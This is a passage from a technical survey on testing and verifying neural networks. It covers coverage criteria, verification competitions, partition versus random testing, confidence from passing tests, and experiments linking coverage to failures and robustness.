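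The proof also measures distance as the sum of the changes to all the pixels, and wrongly assumes that every image is then within τ/2 of a grid image. An image halfway between grid values in two pixels is τ away from the nearest grid image, and one halfway between them in 784 pixels is 392·τ away. The assumption is true for the maximum norm, so using that norm for L as well would repair the argument.

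Even with a sound condition, the search is enormous. Wicker and colleagues estimate roughly 1000^20 states for small images and 50000^100 for large ones, so they sample the possibilities. Sampling can find adversarial examples but can't rule them out in any reasonable time. They had not yet found a safe network. On a prize-winning network that recognises traffic lights, changing an average of about five of an image's 37,632 values was enough to change the answer.

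*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) extends the method to give upper and lower limits on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The distance to any adversarial example the search finds is an upper limit. A lower limit takes much more computation, since it requires showing that no adversarial example is closer than that limit.

### Safety coverage

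Sun and colleagues credit this work with a criterion they call safety coverage. As they describe it, the criterion divides the input space into "hyper-rectangles" (boxes with any number of dimensions), each containing the inputs with one activation pattern, and requires a test in every box.

This definition merges two different ways of dividing the input space. The grid of Wicker and colleagues consists of evenly spaced images and doesn't depend on activation patterns. Classes of inputs that share an activation pattern are usually not boxes; in the example network, the inputs that switch on h1 and h2 but not h3 form a triangle. The difference matters because testing a fine grid gives a guarantee when L is known, but running one test per activation pattern does not.

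Sun and colleagues also cite Wicker and colleagues for the result that full safety coverage is NP-hard, but none of the four theorems in the Wicker paper is about hardness. Sun, Huang and colleagues published a later version of their own paper as *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. It no longer uses the term "NP-hard" and calls the criterion intractable because networks have so many dimensions.

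The problem is still at least as hard as they first said. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems by Edoardo Manino that show this clearly. The problems are based on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle with conditions such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true". Solving a puzzle means deciding whether any choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions, and no known method does this quickly for every puzzle.

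Manino turns each 3-SAT puzzle into a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that can produce a certain output if and only if the puzzle has a solution. We can add a neuron that switches on exactly when the network produces that output. Covering all the network's activation patterns then shows whether this neuron can switch on, and so whether the puzzle has a solution. A method that covered every pattern quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

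Estimating how far a test set is from full coverage is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that even approximating the number of linear regions is hard for networks with two or more hidden layers.

In slides on the work of Sun and colleagues, Xiaowei Huang equates going through all the activation patterns with formal verification, a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour. He says there are more than 2^10,000 patterns. The two are equivalent only if the tester proves something about each pattern instead of running one test in it.

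### Replacing each test with a proof

Since each activation pattern has its own linear formula, linear programming can determine whether any input with that pattern gets a wrong answer.

In the example network, a solver would look for two kinds of failure in each class:

- an input whose sum is above 0.5 and whose score is 0 or less
- an input whose sum is 0.5 or less and whose score is above 0.

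That makes 14 problems for the seven classes. The solver would prove the network correct in the two homogeneous classes and return a failing input in each of the other five, regardless of which inputs a tester had tried there. In the class where all three neurons are on, for example, it could return (2, 2), where the score is −2.5.

Large networks have too many patterns to check separately, so verification tools try to deal with many at once. The usual method, branch and bound, computes rough limits on the score for a whole region and splits the region only if they are inconclusive. Suppose the tool has to prove that the example network answers A whenever both inputs are between 0.4 and 0.6:

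1. The outputs of h1 and h2 are between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum that enters h3 is between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output is between 0 and 0.2.
2. The score is therefore at least 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. Since this is below 0, the answer could still be B.
3. The tool splits the region according to whether h3 is on. If it is off, the score is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.
4. If h3 is on, the score is 1.5 − x1 − x2, which is also at least 0.3. The network always answers A in this region.

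The rough bound failed because it combined the lowest outputs of h1 and h2 with the highest output of h3, and these can't occur together. Modern tools track some of the dependencies between neurons by passing linear formulas through the layers instead of plain ranges. They may also divide the problem into cases by splitting a neuron's states or the input region. A difficult problem can still require an exponential number of splits.

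### How large a network the tools can handle

An annual competition compares these tools on problems that each consist of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The property usually concerns a limited region of inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

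The networks in the 2026 competition varied greatly in size. The table counts their parameters, which are the weights and constants that training sets.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A safety property for every state within set limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten properties of the turning advice |
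| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if no value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The label stays the same under small changes |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same under changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Changing one pixel of a photograph can affect VGGNet16 in far fewer ways than changing all of them, so a proof for one pixel is little evidence that the tool could handle the whole image. The vision transformers were much smaller than ordinary ones because larger ones are so hard to verify.

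Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on six classifiers trained this way. One classified 84% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the verification tool α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stayed correct if no pixel value changed by more than 2/255. With a limit of 8/255, a similar network classified only 57% correctly, and the tool could prove this for 35%. Across the six networks, the tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

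These proofs also cover only the regions around chosen images. Filling the space of CIFAR-10 images with boxes that extend 2/255 in each direction from their centres would take more than 10^5,500 boxes. For the safety certificates, by contrast, a tool can prove a property for every state within the set limits, which is the kind of guarantee that full coverage was supposed to provide. This is possible because the networks have at most six inputs and engineers can write down what a safe state is.

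An error in the program that produces a proof can make the proof wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Part of the difficulty is that many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer running the network rounds the numbers. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

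Building a verification tool has become easier. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 problems, and its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

### A limited list of possible faults

For conventional software, a tester can sometimes get a guarantee from a few tests by assuming that only certain faults are possible. Suppose we know that the ticket program charges 5 below some whole-number cut-off age and 10 from that age up, but the programmer may have chosen the wrong cut-off. Tests with ages 11 and 12 are then enough. If an eleven-year-old pays 5 and a twelve-year-old pays 10, the cut-off is above 11 and at most 12, so it must be 12 and the program is correct for every age.

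Testers call such a test set complete for the given list of faults, because every correct program passes it and every program with a listed fault fails at least one test. The guarantee doesn't extend to other faults. If the programmer had also added a special price for people aged 40, both tests would still pass.

Wen-ling Huang and Jan Peleska developed complete test sets of this kind for conventional controllers, such as those that monitor a train's speed. The inputs may vary continuously, but the controller has a finite number of internal states and outputs. The tester starts from a model of the correct behaviour and divides the inputs into equivalence classes. The proof assumes that the real controller has at most a given number of states and doesn't divide the inputs more finely than the tester allowed for. Relaxing either assumption increases the number of tests, and allowing for extra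 states can increase it exponentially.

These assumptions are reasonable for a controller built from a design, because its engineers know what its states should be and can list likely mistakes, such as a wrong limit or a missing transition. A trained network has no such design. Nobody decided what the weight on h3 should be, so we have no intended value to compare it with. If we knew what it should be and that every other weight was right, a single test at (1, 1) would be enough to check it, because the score there is 1.5 plus the weight. But training sets all the weights together, and any of them could contribute to a failure.

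We could try to use a broader list that includes every ReLU network of a certain size. But a few extra neurons are enough to defeat any finite test set. Suppose that no test of the example network has an x1 between 1 and 1.02. Now add this to the score:

1000·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2000·ReLU(x1 − 1.01) + 1000·ReLU(x1 − 1.02)

The sum is 0 outside the gap and rises to 10 in the middle of it. All the tests give the same results as before, but the network now outputs A whenever x1 is 1.01, even if x2 is −2. If the tester adds a test in the gap, the same change can be made in a narrower gap.

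A limit on the Lipschitz constant would rule out this change, since the added score has a slope of 1,000. In effect, such a limit restricts the possible faults to those without sudden jumps. For a network, it is the nearest equivalent to Huang and Peleska's assumptions, but it requires far more tests.

### Testing or verification

Testing and verification differ in how they provide knowledge about untested inputs. Running one input per activation pattern is only testing, and provides no such knowledge. Complete test sets are also a form of testing, but they come with a proof about every program on a list. That proof applies to the real program only if it is on the list, which can't be established by running the tests.

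A solver that examines a whole region is doing verification, since it works from the weights and can prove a property without running tests. Checking a grid with a known Lipschitz constant combines testing and verification, because the tester runs the network but relies on a bound proved from its weights. If the tester only estimates the constant from sampled inputs, the guarantee is lost, because the network may change faster between those inputs.

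## Sampling by class compared with random sampling

Unless the tester can prove something about a class, a passing test from that class is a sample of one. The tester could instead draw the same number of inputs at random from the whole input space, without defining classes. The better method depends on whether the tests are meant to find failures or to estimate how often the network will fail in use.

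### The chance of finding a failure

Let θ be the failure rate, the probability that a randomly drawn input fails. One random test passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − θ)^n

Suppose the tester instead draws n1 inputs at random from class 1, n2 from class 2 and so on up to class k, and the classes have failure rates θ1 to θk. The chance is then

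1 − (1 − θ1)^n1 × (1 − θ2)^n2 × … × (1 − θk)^nk

For the example network, θ is 0.42. The table compares how many of seven random tests would fall in each activation pattern, on average, with the one test per pattern that full coverage requires.

| Neurons on | Failure rate of the class | Average number of seven random tests that land there | Tests under full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.75 | 1 |
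| h1 | 0.54 | 1.53 | 1 |
| h2 | 0.54 | 1.53 | 1 |
| h1, h2 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| h1, h3 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 1 |
| h2, h3 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 1 |
| h1, h2, h3 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 1 |

Seven random tests have a 97.8% chance of finding at least one failure, slightly more than the 97.1% for one random test in each class. They also find more failures on average, 3.0 compared with 2.1. Covering every class puts three of the seven tests in tiny classes where the network rarely or never fails, and only one in the large class where it usually fails.

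### Simulations with imaginary programs

Duran and Ntafos compared the two methods by simulation in 1984, and Hamlet and Taylor later repeated and varied their work. The simulated programs had 25 or 50 classes of random sizes, with one test in each class. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%; otherwise its rate was below 4.9%. So nearly every class was close to homogeneous, which should favour testing by class.

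Sampling by class had only a small advantage over random sampling. When Hamlet and Taylor ran 25 tests of each kind, the class tests found a failure in 68% of cases and the random tests in 58%. On average, 32 random tests were as good as 25 class tests, so random testing takes less effort if a class test takes over 28% more effort than a random test.

Making the classes more homogeneous helped class tests only a little relative to random tests. When each class had a failure rate either above 80% or below 20%, random tests were 99% as effective as class tests, and they were still 85% as effective when the rates were either above 99% or below 1%. Making the failing classes small helped more, because random tests then seldom reached them. In one such run, the class tests found a failure in 71% of cases and the random tests in 48%.

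Hamlet and Taylor concluded that the advantage of classes comes only from running extra tests where failures are likely. A few classes with very high failure rates help more than many homogeneous ones with ordinary failure rates. This undermines the usual case for coverage, which depends on inputs in a class behaving alike, not on how likely each class is to fail. Surprise coverage has a better rationale on this view, because it gives rare, strange inputs more tests than random sampling would. This helps if the network fails on them more often.

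The imaginary programs failed on about 4% of inputs, which Hamlet and Taylor considered unrealistically high for released software. That rate isn't high for a neural network; the image classifiers in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiments had error rates of around 30%.

### When classes win and when they lose

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the question with algebra instead of simulations. Testing by class does well if failures are concentrated in some class and badly if most of the tests go to classes with few or no failures. Suppose one class holds 99% of the inputs and fails on 10% of them, while nine tiny classes never fail. One test per class has a 10% chance of finding a failure, but ten random tests have a 65% chance.

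Weyuker and Jeng also found that if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests, sampling by class is at least as likely as random sampling to find a failure. The four quadrants of the example network's square are the same size, and their failure rates are 0.72, 0.48, 0.48 and 0. One test in each quadrant has a 92.5% chance of finding a failure, compared with 88.8% for four random tests.

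Chen and Yu extended this result to classes of different sizes, as Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) recount in *Proportional sampling strategy*. If each class gets tests in proportion to its size, testing by class is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are.

A short proof uses two kinds of average. Let p1 to pk be the classes' shares of the input space. Class i then gets n × pi tests, and the probability that all n tests pass is

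[(1 − θ1)^p1 × (1 − θ2)^p2 × … × (1 − θk)^pk]^n

The expression in square brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the classes' success rates. For random tests, the corresponding number is 1 − θ, the weighted arithmetic mean of the same rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so proportional class tests are never more likely than random tests to miss every failure. The two methods are equally likely to do so only if every class has the same failure rate.

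Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation has this guarantee. Any other allocation gives some class less than its share of the tests, and all the failures might be in that class. A tester with good reason to suspect a particular class may still do better by testing it more heavily, but loses the guarantee.

Coverage criteria ignore the sizes of classes, since one test is enough to cover a class of any size. For the example network's activation patterns, allocating tests in exact proportion to class size takes at least 32 tests: eight with no neuron on, seven in each of the other three large classes and one in each of the three small ones. When exact proportions are impossible, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with one test per class and giving each further test to the class with the fewest tests for its size. With only seven tests, this gives one test per class, which did slightly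 worse than random testing. The method also requires the sizes of the classes, which nobody knows for a large network.

A tester can avoid these problems by dividing the input space into as many equal parts as there are tests. Chen and colleagues report an experiment that did this for published programs with planted errors. This method improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at most.

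Even perfect classes are worth only a limited extra cost. Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, imagined a method that tests every homogeneous class exactly once. They measured its progress by the share of the input space that lies in classes already tested. If the goal is a share x, random testing gets there sooner on average once a class test takes more than

1 / (e·x − e·x²)

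times as long as a random one, where e is about 2.718. For x = 90%, the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a class test must take less than 41. For x = 99%, it rises to 37, because random tests take a long time to reach the last small classes.

These times include checking the output. When a person has to label every test image, working out its class adds almost no time, so the limit is easy to meet. A long search for an input in an uncovered class could still exceed it. Because real classes are mixed, the true limit is lower than the one the formula gives.

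### Finding more failures or removing the important ones

The chance of finding a failure is an incomplete measure, because some failures matter more than others. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) asked how often a program would still fail after its developers repaired whatever the tests exposed. They compared tests chosen to find failures with tests drawn from the operational distribution, which gives the probability of each input in actual use.

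They define a failure region as a set of failing inputs that one repair removes. In one of their examples, a program has six failure regions. A large one causes failures in 1% of uses and five small ones in 0.1% each, so the program fails in 1.5% of uses. The goal is to reduce this to 1% or less, which requires removing either the large region or all five small ones.

The tester has six classes, each containing one failure region. A test in the large region's class has only a 1% chance of hitting it, but a test in any other class has a 50% chance of hitting the small region there. The results of six tests are:

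| | One test per class | Six tests from the operational distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one failure | 96.9% | 8.7% |
| Chance of reaching the goal | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Average failure rate after repairs | 1.24% | 1.44% |

The class tests almost always find something to repair, but they are less likely to reach the goal because they have only one chance of hitting the large region, while the operational tests have six. On average, the class tests still leave a slightly better program because they remove several small regions.

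Which method leaves the lower failure rate can also depend on the number of tests. In another example, a program has one large failure region that class tests hit easily and 19 small ones that they almost always miss. After 400 tests and the resulting repairs, the failure rate is 0.23% with class testing and 0.25% with operational testing. The rates are equal at about 1,318 tests. By 10,000, operational testing has reduced the rate to 0.07%, while the rate with class testing is still 0.19%.

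Frankl and colleagues chose the numbers in both examples to show what is possible rather than typical. They also assumed that every repair removes exactly one failure region and causes no new failures. This assumption is strong even for ordinary software, and it is harder still to defend for a network, where retraining changes many weights at once and can turn right answers into wrong ones.

### How much confidence passing tests give

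When every test passes, the tester wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. Suppose the goal is 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, n random tests would all pass with probability 0.999^n. The tester needs enough tests to bring this down to 5% or less:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

So 2,995 passing tests are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the network's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this particular network is good enough.

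As a rule of thumb, the number of passing random tests needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence is about three divided by that rate. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that 99% confidence in a rate below one in a million takes 4.6 million tests. If class testing is about as good as random testing, one test in each of 100 classes supports high confidence only in a rate below about 1 in 25. For the example network, even seven passing random tests would rule out only failure rates above 35%.

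The calculation requires tests drawn independently from the operational distribution. Suppose 10% of a driving network's inputs will be night scenes, but all 2,995 test images show daytime. If every test passes, the network probably fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 daytime images. It might still fail on every night image, about 10% of all inputs, and more daytime tests would not rule that out.

A test set built for coverage has the same problem. A tool that keeps altering images until they activate new neurons doesn't draw them with the probabilities they have in actual use. Even if all the images pass, the formula gives no limit on the failure rate in use, however many images there are. The tests that guided a repair don't count towards the 2,995 either, because the developers changed the network to pass them, so the repaired network needs a fresh sample.

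If each class gets tests in proportion to its probability in use, and the tester draws inputs within each class with the frequencies they have in use, the inequality between the two averages still applies. A network with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is then no more likely to pass every test than it would be with purely random tests, so 2,995 passing tests still give at least 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

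The operational distribution is often hard to know. Chen and colleagues point out that a new product has no record of use, that use changes over time, and that different customers use the same product differently. They also cite the objection that software should cope with rare events, which operational tests almost never include. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (1985), Hamlet warns against replacing the unknown distribution with a uniform one. Real radar signals, for example, have a structure that nearly all random inputs lack. Similarly, tests on uniformly random images would show almost nothing about how a network handles photographs.

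### Weighting small cells by use

The same approach can estimate the reliability of a network from many small regions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the input space into cells and estimate two numbers for each: the probability that an input in use falls in the cell, and the share of the cell that the network misclassifies. The overall probability of an error is

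(probability of cell 1 × error share of cell 1) + (probability of cell 2 × error share of cell 2) + …

The activation patterns of the example network can serve as cells. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the sum is 0.42. If 90% of inputs in use leave all neurons off, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the class with all neurons on, the sum is 0.1 × 0.82, or about 0.08. The network, its classes and the coverage of any given test set are the same in both cases.

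In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the method further and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They keep the cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label, so one labelled image can supply the correct answer for many altered versions of it. They estimate the proportion of each cell that fails, whereas a verification tool would usually check whether the cell contains any failure. The method can therefore handle cells where some inputs fail and others don't, because the sum over cells uses only each cell's failure proportion.

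The numbers needed for the estimate are hard to get. With cells as small as those in the Lipschitz argument, a tester could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible images. The estimate would then depend on how well the chosen cells represent the rest, and on an operational distribution that the tester also has to estimate from data.

### Looking for an overlooked class of obstacles

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use classes to decide how long to test. Their subject is a network that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. They put two images in the same class if one can change smoothly into the other while the network keeps answering "obstacle". Their procedure has three steps:

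1. Draw random images of real obstacles until every known class contains at least one, and repeat this many times to estimate how likely each class is.
2. Suppose that the network misses some further kind of obstacle, which occurs with probability p. Calculate how many runs would very probably include it.
3. Extend the tests to that number. If no such obstacle turns up, conclude with the chosen confidence that the known classes are complete.

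Step 1 is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a set. The number depends mostly on the rarest cards. Seven chosen inputs are enough to reach all seven activation patterns in the example network, but random sampling takes about 59 inputs on average. It would take about 18 if the patterns were equally likely.

Gleirscher and colleagues offer this procedure as an alternative to counting errors in a random sample, but both need a huge number of tests when errors are rare. To have a 95% chance of drawing an obstacle that occurs once in 1,000 images, a tester needs 2,995 images, however many other classes there are. An image of a real obstacle fits none of the classes if and only if the network outputs "no obstacle", so looking for an overlooked class is the same as looking for an ordinary failure.

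Their safety calculation relies mainly on redundancy. Each detection module combines a network with a conventional image-processing program. They assume that each of the two misses 4% of obstacles, a figure in line with published reports. If the misses are independent, both fail together with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. With three independent modules and two obstacles (or spells of degraded images) a day, the rate of dangerous misses is

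(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

They consider a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour tolerable. But if all three modules always failed on the same images, the rate would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, over a thousand times the limit. They propose checking whether the two channels within a module are independent by comparing which pixels each relied on. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later report by members of the same group, also covers estimating a classifier's error.

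### Estimating what the tests have not reached

A coverage percentage gives every class the same weight, but a tester may want to know how often inputs in use will fall in a class that no test has reached. If the tests are a random sample from actual use, there is a simple estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, published in 1953:

probability of an unseen class ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of tests

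If many classes have turned up only once, many more probably haven't turned up at all. The formula needs neither a list of the classes nor their total number, so it works for criteria that have no known maximum.

In Ma and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 top-k patterns, so one pattern must have occurred twice and the other 4,998 once. The estimate is therefore 4,998 / 5,000, meaning that about 99.96% of new photographs of the same kind would fall in classes that no test had reached. For the digit reader with k = 3, where 10,000 images produced 9,684 patterns, the estimate is at least 93.7%.

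With samples of this size, the estimate is fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.618 / n, which for 5,000 tests corresponds to a typical error of about one percentage point. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) use a search algorithm to construct a better formula for each sample, which also uses the number of classes that occurred twice, three times and so on. Its average squared error is about 80% of the original's. It beat the original in over 96% of runs with at least as many samples as classes, but this condition would rarely hold when the classes are activation patterns in large networks.

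One test may be too few to be informative about a class. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to classes with too little data. The tester sets a minimum number of examples per class and estimates how often inputs in use will fall in a class with fewer.

If every class were homogeneous and every test passed, failures could occur only in classes that no test had reached, so the probability of an unseen class would also be an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit does not hold when classes are mixed. In the faulty example network, the probability of an unseen class falls to zero once the tests have reached all seven activation patterns, although the fault remains.

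## Experiments on coverage and failures

Coverage could be useful without any guarantee if test sets with higher coverage tended to find more failures, as most of the field assumes. Guo and colleagues counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing published by May 2025, and error detection was the most common subject.

These experiments use coverage to judge an existing test set, such as a collection of photographs, or to guide a search, for example by keeping every altered image that raises coverage. A criterion that works for one purpose might not work for the other.

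### Early results in favour of coverage

Tian and colleagues found that neuron coverage correlated with steering angle in one of their three driving networks, which suggested that coverage is related to what a network does. But the correlation is not evidence about errors, since a network should steer differently on a bend than on a straight road.

In *DeepGauge*, Ma and colleagues made adversarial examples with standard attacks, added them to the original test images, and found that coverage rose under most of their criteria. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) quote Ma and colleagues' conclusion that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of detecting a network's defects.

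This comparison could not have shown a fall in coverage, because adding tests never lowers the number of targets hit. A fair control would add the same number of ordinary images. Even with that control, a larger rise from adversarial examples would show only that they produce unusual activity inside the network. An unusual input that the network handles correctly can raise coverage just as much.

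Other early evidence came from retraining. Yan and colleagues quote a gain in accuracy of up to 3% for networks retrained on inputs from DeepXplore, and a gain of up to 77.5% against adversarial examples for retraining guided by surprise adequacy. But training on adversarial examples usually helps against similar ones, however they were chosen. To show that coverage contributed to the gain, the experiment would need a second network retrained on the same number of examples, chosen without using coverage.

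Pei and colleagues also checked whether aiming for neuron coverage made the generated images more diverse. They measured diversity by adding up the pixel differences between each new image and its original. Adding random noise to the originals would also score well on that measure.

### The effect of test-set size

Larger test sets usually reach more classes and also contain more failures. Coverage and failures can therefore rise together even if reaching more classes doesn't help find failures.

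Suppose a tester draws many random test sets for the example network and records two numbers for each set: how many activation patterns it covers and how many failures it contains. The correlation between the two depends on how the tester chooses the sizes:

| Test sets compared | Correlation between patterns covered and failures |
|---|---|
| All have 7 inputs | −0.09 |
| All have 28 inputs | −0.17 |
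| Half have 7 inputs and half have 28 | 0.64 |

The first two correlations are negative because a set that covers more patterns has to use some of its tests in the three small classes, where the network rarely or never fails. For sets of equal size, the covariance (which has the same sign as the correlation) is the sum over all classes of

(probability that exactly one test lands in the class) × (failure rate of the class − overall failure rate)

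In a set of 28 tests, small classes are the most likely to contain exactly one test, and their failure rates are below average. Mixing test sets of different sizes hides this. The extra failures come from running more tests, but a tester who saw only the 0.64 might attribute them to covering more patterns.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) kept every test set at 100 images. They modified two standard attacks to also spread activity more evenly over the neurons of a layer, so that more neurons would pass the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, this raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value.

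The experiments used 2,095 test sets made from handwritten digits, small photographs and frames filmed from a moving car. The eight networks tested had between 478 and 563,210 neurons. For the image classifiers, a failure was a wrong label. For the driving networks, 25 steering-angle intervals of 2 degrees each served as labels.

Tests of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused a failure. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Both strongly positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit reader under the same attack. A smaller digit reader of the same type had correlations of −0.23 and −0.18 under the same conditions.

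Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined whether the images stayed natural and whether the networks' answers stayed balanced across the labels. They measured naturalness in two ways. The Inception Score is high if each image is clearly recognisable as one thing and the set contains many different things. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of the altered images with those of the originals, and a low value means the two sets are similar.

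| Property of the test set | Strong correlations in coverage's favour, out of 64 | Correlations against coverage, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Balance of the network's answers | 3 | 21 |

Raising neuron coverage can also skew a network's answers towards one class. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit that the network had labelled correctly and altered them to raise neuron coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but 45% of the network's answers were then "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making other digits resemble an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

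An attack optimised for two goals usually does worse at each than an attack optimised for one, which is a simpler explanation for the fall in failures than a defect in neuron coverage. Without the coverage goal, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average, and the rate fell steadily to 35% as Harel-Canada and colleagues gave coverage more weight. This is good evidence against making neuron coverage a goal of the search. It doesn't show that a set of ordinary photographs with high coverage reveals fewer failures than one with low coverage, and the researchers don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

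They also ran the DeepXplore and DeepTest tools on digits and driving images. Only one correlation was strong enough to support coverage on any of the three properties, and it came from DeepTest. Many of the driving images that the tools generated were completely white but kept their original steering labels. A white image gives no information about how to steer, so an answer that differs from the label is not a failure of the network.

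Guo and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Riccio and Tonella compared several test generators and had people check the generated inputs. The inputs were often valid images, but their correct labels had frequently changed. If a tool alters an image of a 3 so that people read it as an 8, and the network classifies it as an 8, the tool reports a failure even though the classification is correct.

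### Coverage-guided search compared with attacks

Yan and colleagues compared a coverage-guided tool, DeepHunter, with PGD, one of the two attacks that Harel-Canada and colleagues adapted. DeepHunter makes changes such as blurring an image, rotating it or adjusting its brightness, and uses coverage to decide which altered images to alter again. PGD instead uses the gradient to find the small pixel changes that increase the network's error fastest.

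DeepHunter found adversarial examples, but coverage-guided tools usually changed inputs more than the gradient-based attacks did, and people could see the changes. Effective adversarial examples also didn't necessarily raise coverage, so a tool that keeps only inputs with new coverage may discard some of them.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) extended the comparison to more datasets, network designs and methods. Guo and colleagues reported that the gradient-based methods again found more errors.

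Neither comparison isolates the effect of coverage, because DeepHunter and PGD differ in how they alter images as well as in what guides them. The direct test is to run the same tool with and without coverage guidance. In their survey, Guo and colleagues found 36 papers on test generation that report how many errors or inputs a tool produced, but only eight that examine what coverage guidance contributed. They conclude that its effect on test generation has not been explored enough.

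A count of errors can also exaggerate what a tool has achieved. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Yuanyuan Yuan, Shuai Wang and Zhendong Su found that generators produce many redundant errors from a small number of alterations. If a network fails on dark images, a tool can report thousands of failures by darkening thousands of photographs. Fine-tuning on such inputs can make the network more fragile, because the properties it learns from different inputs may conflict.

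### Coverage, robustness and retraining

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether coverage is related to the quality of the network itself. They trained 25 networks to classify digits and small photographs, then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack each time, for a total of 100 networks. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

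They measured eight forms of coverage on the standard test images and compared them with two measures of robustness: an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image can change before the network's answer might change. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz limit. The only positive correlation with robustness was a weak one, for strong neuron activation coverage on the small photographs.

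These results have little bearing on how to judge a test set, because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network and so compared networks rather than test sets. There is no obvious reason why a robust network would activate more neurons than a fragile one on the same images. The Lipschitz measure is also crude, because they multiplied the limits for the separate layers, and the resulting error can grow with each added layer.

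In the second part of the experiment, Dong and colleagues added the adversarial examples to the test set and measured how much coverage rose. They then checked whether the networks with the largest rises had also gained the most robustness from retraining. They found no positive correlation for any criterion. For top-k neuron coverage on the small photographs, the correlation with the CLEVER score was negative.

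Yan and colleagues used coverage to choose the training examples. For each of eight networks, they generated many adversarial examples and picked the 250 that raised coverage most. They added these to the training data, then repeated the selection until they had added 2,500. This gave 11 training sets, including the original, and they trained a network on each.

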